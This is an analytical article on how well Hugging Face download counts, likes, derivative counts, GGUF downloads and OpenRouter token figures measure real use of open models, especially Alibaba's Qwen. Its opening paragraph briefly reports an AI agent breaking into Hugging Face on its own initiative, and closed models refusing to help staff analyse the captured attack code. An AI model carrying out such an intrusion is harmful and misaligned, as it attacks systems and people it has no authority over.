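An organization can rely on a model without adding much to its download count. The August report describes a break-in at Hugging Face by an AI agent acting on its own initiative. Staff tried to analyze the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team completed the analysis on its own machines with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which probably took only a few downloads. Some businesses build whole products from open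 models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer model from a large Chinese open model, as Interconnects notes, and Cursor's customers can use Composer without sending any requests to the Hub.

### Why one small model has 1.55 billion downloads

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads from January to July, about three quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Yet it had only 5,156 likes, 华尔街见闻 reports. A like is a click on a button on the model's page, and each account can give a model only one.

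The model turns a short text into a list of 384 numbers. Suppose a company wants customers to be able to search 10,000 short help articles. Its program runs the model once on each article and stores the 10,000 lists. When a customer types "I can't get into my account", the program runs the model on the question to get another list. It multiplies the question's numbers by the matching numbers for each article and adds up the results. The article with the highest sum is the closest in meaning, because the model scales every list so that the squares of its numbers add up to the same total. The best match may be an article about resetting passwords, even if it shares no words with the question. Many chatbots use the same method to find relevant passages in a company's documents before a much larger model writes the answer.

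The Hub counted an average of 7.3 million downloads of the model a day. It has only about 23 million parameters, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and many tutorials use it as their example. Companies have a reason to keep using it, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable and switching would mean processing all their documents again. A program may also download the model again each time it starts on a blank machine, as happens in automated tests.

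theCUBE Research sees this as real adoption, because a model that developers have built into running software stays in use long after its launch. That is probably true of many of the 1.55 billion downloads. But a forgotten test can also request a model for years, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

Downloads are an even poorer guide to how much computing a model does. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so Qwen3.8-27B does nearly 1,200 times as much computing per token as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Ten models had 24.8% of the downloads in Friedman's July sample, but he warned that spending on computing may not be concentrated in the same way.

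### Likes measure attention

Only one of the 25 models most downloaded in 2026 is also among the 25 with the most likes. None of the 25 most downloaded was published in 2026, and 13 are dated 2022. Some of those may be older, because the Hub began storing creation dates in March 2022 and gives that date to every repository that already existed.

Kimi-K3, which Moonshot released in July, had about 60 downloads per like, while the older all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000. People tend to like a model when it is new and they are reading about it, but a program can keep requesting an old model without anyone visiting its page.

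Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the Hub, and nearly 19,000 in under three months, according to 凤凰网. That is 3.7 times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has. Each account can like a model only once, so automated tests can't inflate likes the way they inflate downloads. But people can like a model without ever running it, and 19,000 accounts are a tiny fraction of the Hub's users.

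### Small models and Qwen's range of sizes

Hugging Face announced its August report, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), on X, where it wrote that small models "still dominate real-world usage". Its evidence is mostly download counts, so the post claims more than the report's own warning about downloads allows.

Among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. Those above 70 billion had 3% of downloads in 2026. Most developers don't have a machine that can run a model that large. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, while one with 1 billion takes up 2 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

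Qwen's most popular language models are small, but most are larger than the models that get most of the Hub's downloads. In Lambert and Brand's May list, which leaves out embedding models, 74% of Qwen's downloads were for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and only 14% were for smaller ones.

Interconnects found that the five most popular Qwen3 models in December 2025 were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, two versions of Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B. Together they had more downloads that month than all the models Interconnects tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

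Models of this size can hold a conversation, summarize a document or sort customer messages. They are convenient for teaching and research experiments because a student can retrain one on a single graphics card. Qwen's download total therefore includes many kinds of use, as well as automated tests, and is weak evidence of how much people use its largest and most capable models.

The shares of downloads for large models differ greatly between publishers:

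| Publisher | Share of 2026 downloads for models above 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Almost all |
| Moonshot | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 55% |
| Zhipu | 39% |
| Nvidia | 14% |
| Meta | 9% |
| Google, Microsoft and IBM | Almost none |

These shares, from 华尔街见闻, change some of the rankings. Meta had about six times as many total downloads as Moonshot, but Moonshot had more downloads of models above 70 billion parameters, with about 33 million to Meta's 20 million.

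The article gives no such share for Qwen, but in Lambert and Brand's list, 3.6% of Qwen's downloads were for models above 50 billion parameters. If the same share applied to the August total, Qwen's large models would have had about 73 million downloads. Qwen's lead over Moonshot would be roughly 2 to 1 for large models, instead of 55 to 1 overall. This is a rough estimate because the list covers lifetime downloads and uses a lower size limit, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from small models, which Moonshot doesn't publish.

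### Why the counts of Qwen derivatives disagree

Publishing a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are in some ways better evidence that people work with it. But the published counts for Qwen range from 113,000 to more than 300,000:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| KrASIA | January | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face's spring report | March | More than 113,000 |
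| The same report, including every model with the Qwen tag | March | More than 200,000 |
| The August report | August | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August | More than 300,000 |
| Hugging Face's autumn report | November | More than 170,000 |

The narrower counts depend on the "base model" that each uploader declares. Suppose a law firm trains Unsloth's compressed Qwen3.8-27B on contracts and publishes the result with Unsloth's version as the declared base. Someone else then converts the law firm's model to GGUF and declares the law firm's version as the base. All three models derive from Qwen's, but only Unsloth's is a direct derivative of a Qwen repository.

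The August report seems to count only direct derivatives. The passage that Constellation Research quotes ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, but Unsloth would have almost none if the report traced each model back to its origin. Unsloth's total must be below Google's 82,506 and, if the ranking treats Meta as one publisher, above 58,000. Many of those models are likely based on Qwen, so 151,448 probably understates how many models ultimately come from Qwen.

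A tag, which is a label on a repository, is looser evidence that a model derives from another. The Hub can add one automatically when the configuration file names the model's architecture, or how its parameters fit together. A count by tag could include all three models in the example, as well as a Qwen derivative whose uploader forgot to fill in the base model. It could also include a model trained from scratch using Qwen's architecture, which isn't a derivative of Qwen's weights.

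Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with each other. At the August report's rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have passed 113,000 around January, about two months before the spring report came out. It would have reached 170,000 around the start of November, shortly before the autumn report.

KrASIA's January figure of more than 200,000, which it attributes to Hugging Face, matches the spring count by tag. Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000, which Fortune also reported, probably comes from a similarly broad count. In spring, the count by tag was about 1.8 times the narrower count. The same ratio in August would give about 268,000, at least 32,000 below Alibaba's figure. The remainder could be models on ModelScope, or the broad count may have grown faster as people built new models from existing derivatives. TNW presents the difference between Alibaba's 300,000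 and Hugging Face's 151,448 as another case of Alibaba claiming more than the Hub recorded, but different counting rules could account for most of it.

Even direct derivatives take very different amounts of work. A hospital might spend months training a model on medical records, while a hobbyist can convert one to GGUF with a few commands. If the August count includes all 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, they make up about 19% of it.

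Most derivatives probably have few users. Across the Hub, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If the same is true of the 151,448 derivatives, about 22,000 of them have at least 200. Products like Cursor's Composer don't appear in the count unless the company publishes the weights.

### Compressed versions for personal computers

Downloads of compressed GGUF files are useful evidence about people who run models on their own computers. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B shrinks from 54 to roughly 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

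According to 华尔街见闻, Qwen's GGUF versions get 39.6 million downloads a month, compared with a little over 20 million for Gemma's and somewhat under 8 million for Llama's. These downloads probably reflect individual decisions more closely than the Hub's ordinary totals do, because someone usually picks a particular file, downloads it once and then opens it from disk without adding to the count. But one person may try three levels of compression before finding one that fits in memory, and each download counts separately.

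Frequent releases also raise download counts. If one person switches to a newer Qwen model four times a year while another keeps the same Llama model, Qwen gains four downloads and Llama gains one at most. Alibaba releases Qwen models often, so Qwen's lead in users may be smaller than its lead in downloads.

The Hub's download counts also cover only part of local use. Ollama has its own model library, and many Mac owners run models in a different format, MLX. The number of repositories labeled as GGUF grew by 464% from January to July, while all model repositories grew by 21.5%. People are publishing far more compressed models, but that doesn't necessarily mean more people are running them.

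### Online use through OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one API. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes, which measures use rather than downloads. Qwen is much less prominent on OpenRouter than in Hugging Face's download counts.

In July, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (roughly, "At 41%, downloads of Chinese open models overtake America's") that Chinese companies made the six most popular models on OpenRouter. The article lists Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. Later in the year, the newest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu together received about a fifth of the requests in a category related to AI agents, according to 凤凰网's account of the autumn report.

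Open Source For You reports "global AI token usage" of 69 trillion tokens for the week of August 3 to 9, but that is the total for one service. Chinese models accounted for 34.25 trillion, or almost half. The figures are split by country, and the American share includes closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so they can't show how Qwen compares with Gemma or Llama. Without a share for Qwen, they suggest only that it had no model at the very top.

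Large models have an advantage on OpenRouter because few developers can run them at home. Moonshot's and MiniMax's models are mostly too big for a personal computer, so their users are likely to pay a hosting company for access. Someone who wants a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model can download it and run it without OpenRouter. This would explain why Qwen leads in downloads while other Chinese developers lead in OpenRouter tokens.

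Coding agents raise token counts too. An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If it takes 50 steps and sends an average of 40,000 tokens each time, one task uses 2 million tokens, as many as 2,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. A few thousand programmers with busy agents can therefore use more tokens than a much larger number of people asking simple questions.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They want to compare or switch between models, and a low price or free trial can quickly change which one they use. OpenRouter's numbers exclude companies that buy Qwen directly from Alibaba Cloud and people who use Qwen's own app. Other services have a different mix of customers. At Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, according to 龙.

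### How far the evidence supports Qwen's lead

Hugging Face writes in the August report that Qwen has become "part of the default workflow for developers" choosing which models to fine-tune and deploy. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The evidence for the claim about fine-tuning is good. Qwen has more direct derivatives than any other source, and new ones appeared at a fairly steady rate throughout the seven months rather than in sharp peaks after each launch. Hugging Face attributes this to Alibaba's regular releases, the range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to The AI Wire.

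Qwen also leads Google and Meta in each of the Hub's measures, but by very different margins:

| Measure | Qwen's lead over Google | Qwen's lead over Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, January to July 2026 | 4.9 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |
| Direct derivatives, all time | 1.8 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Monthly GGUF downloads | Nearly 2 to 1 over Gemma | More than 5 to 1 over Llama |

Qwen's lead is smaller for derivatives and GGUF downloads, the two measures that usually require someone to choose a model deliberately. Automated tests that download Qwen thousands of times don't normally publish derivatives, and most have no reason to fetch GGUF files. Qwen still leads on both measures in the lower rows of the table, so such tests are unlikely to be the only reason for its lead. A ratio of about 2 to 1 is a more cautious estimate than 4.9 to 1 of how many people work with Qwen's models compared with Google's.

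Still, the rows measure different things over different periods. Derivatives have built up over years, which favors Google and Meta. Qwen's lead among models being published now may well be larger than 1.8 or 2.6 to 1. The GGUF row covers only Gemma and Llama, and Google's download total probably leaves out many of its older models.

There is less evidence about deployment, the other half of Hugging Face's sentence. A derivative shows that someone prepared a model, but not that a business deployed it. GGUF downloads are better evidence of use on personal computers, and OpenRouter measures actual use, though mainly of models too large to run at home. The small Qwen models inside companies' own software may be the largest group, but downloads are the only public measure of their use.

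Research papers are another way to check how much a model is used, because scientists normally name the models they use. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one. Counting how many of those papers used Qwen, Gemma or Llama would show which family researchers work with, regardless of download counts.
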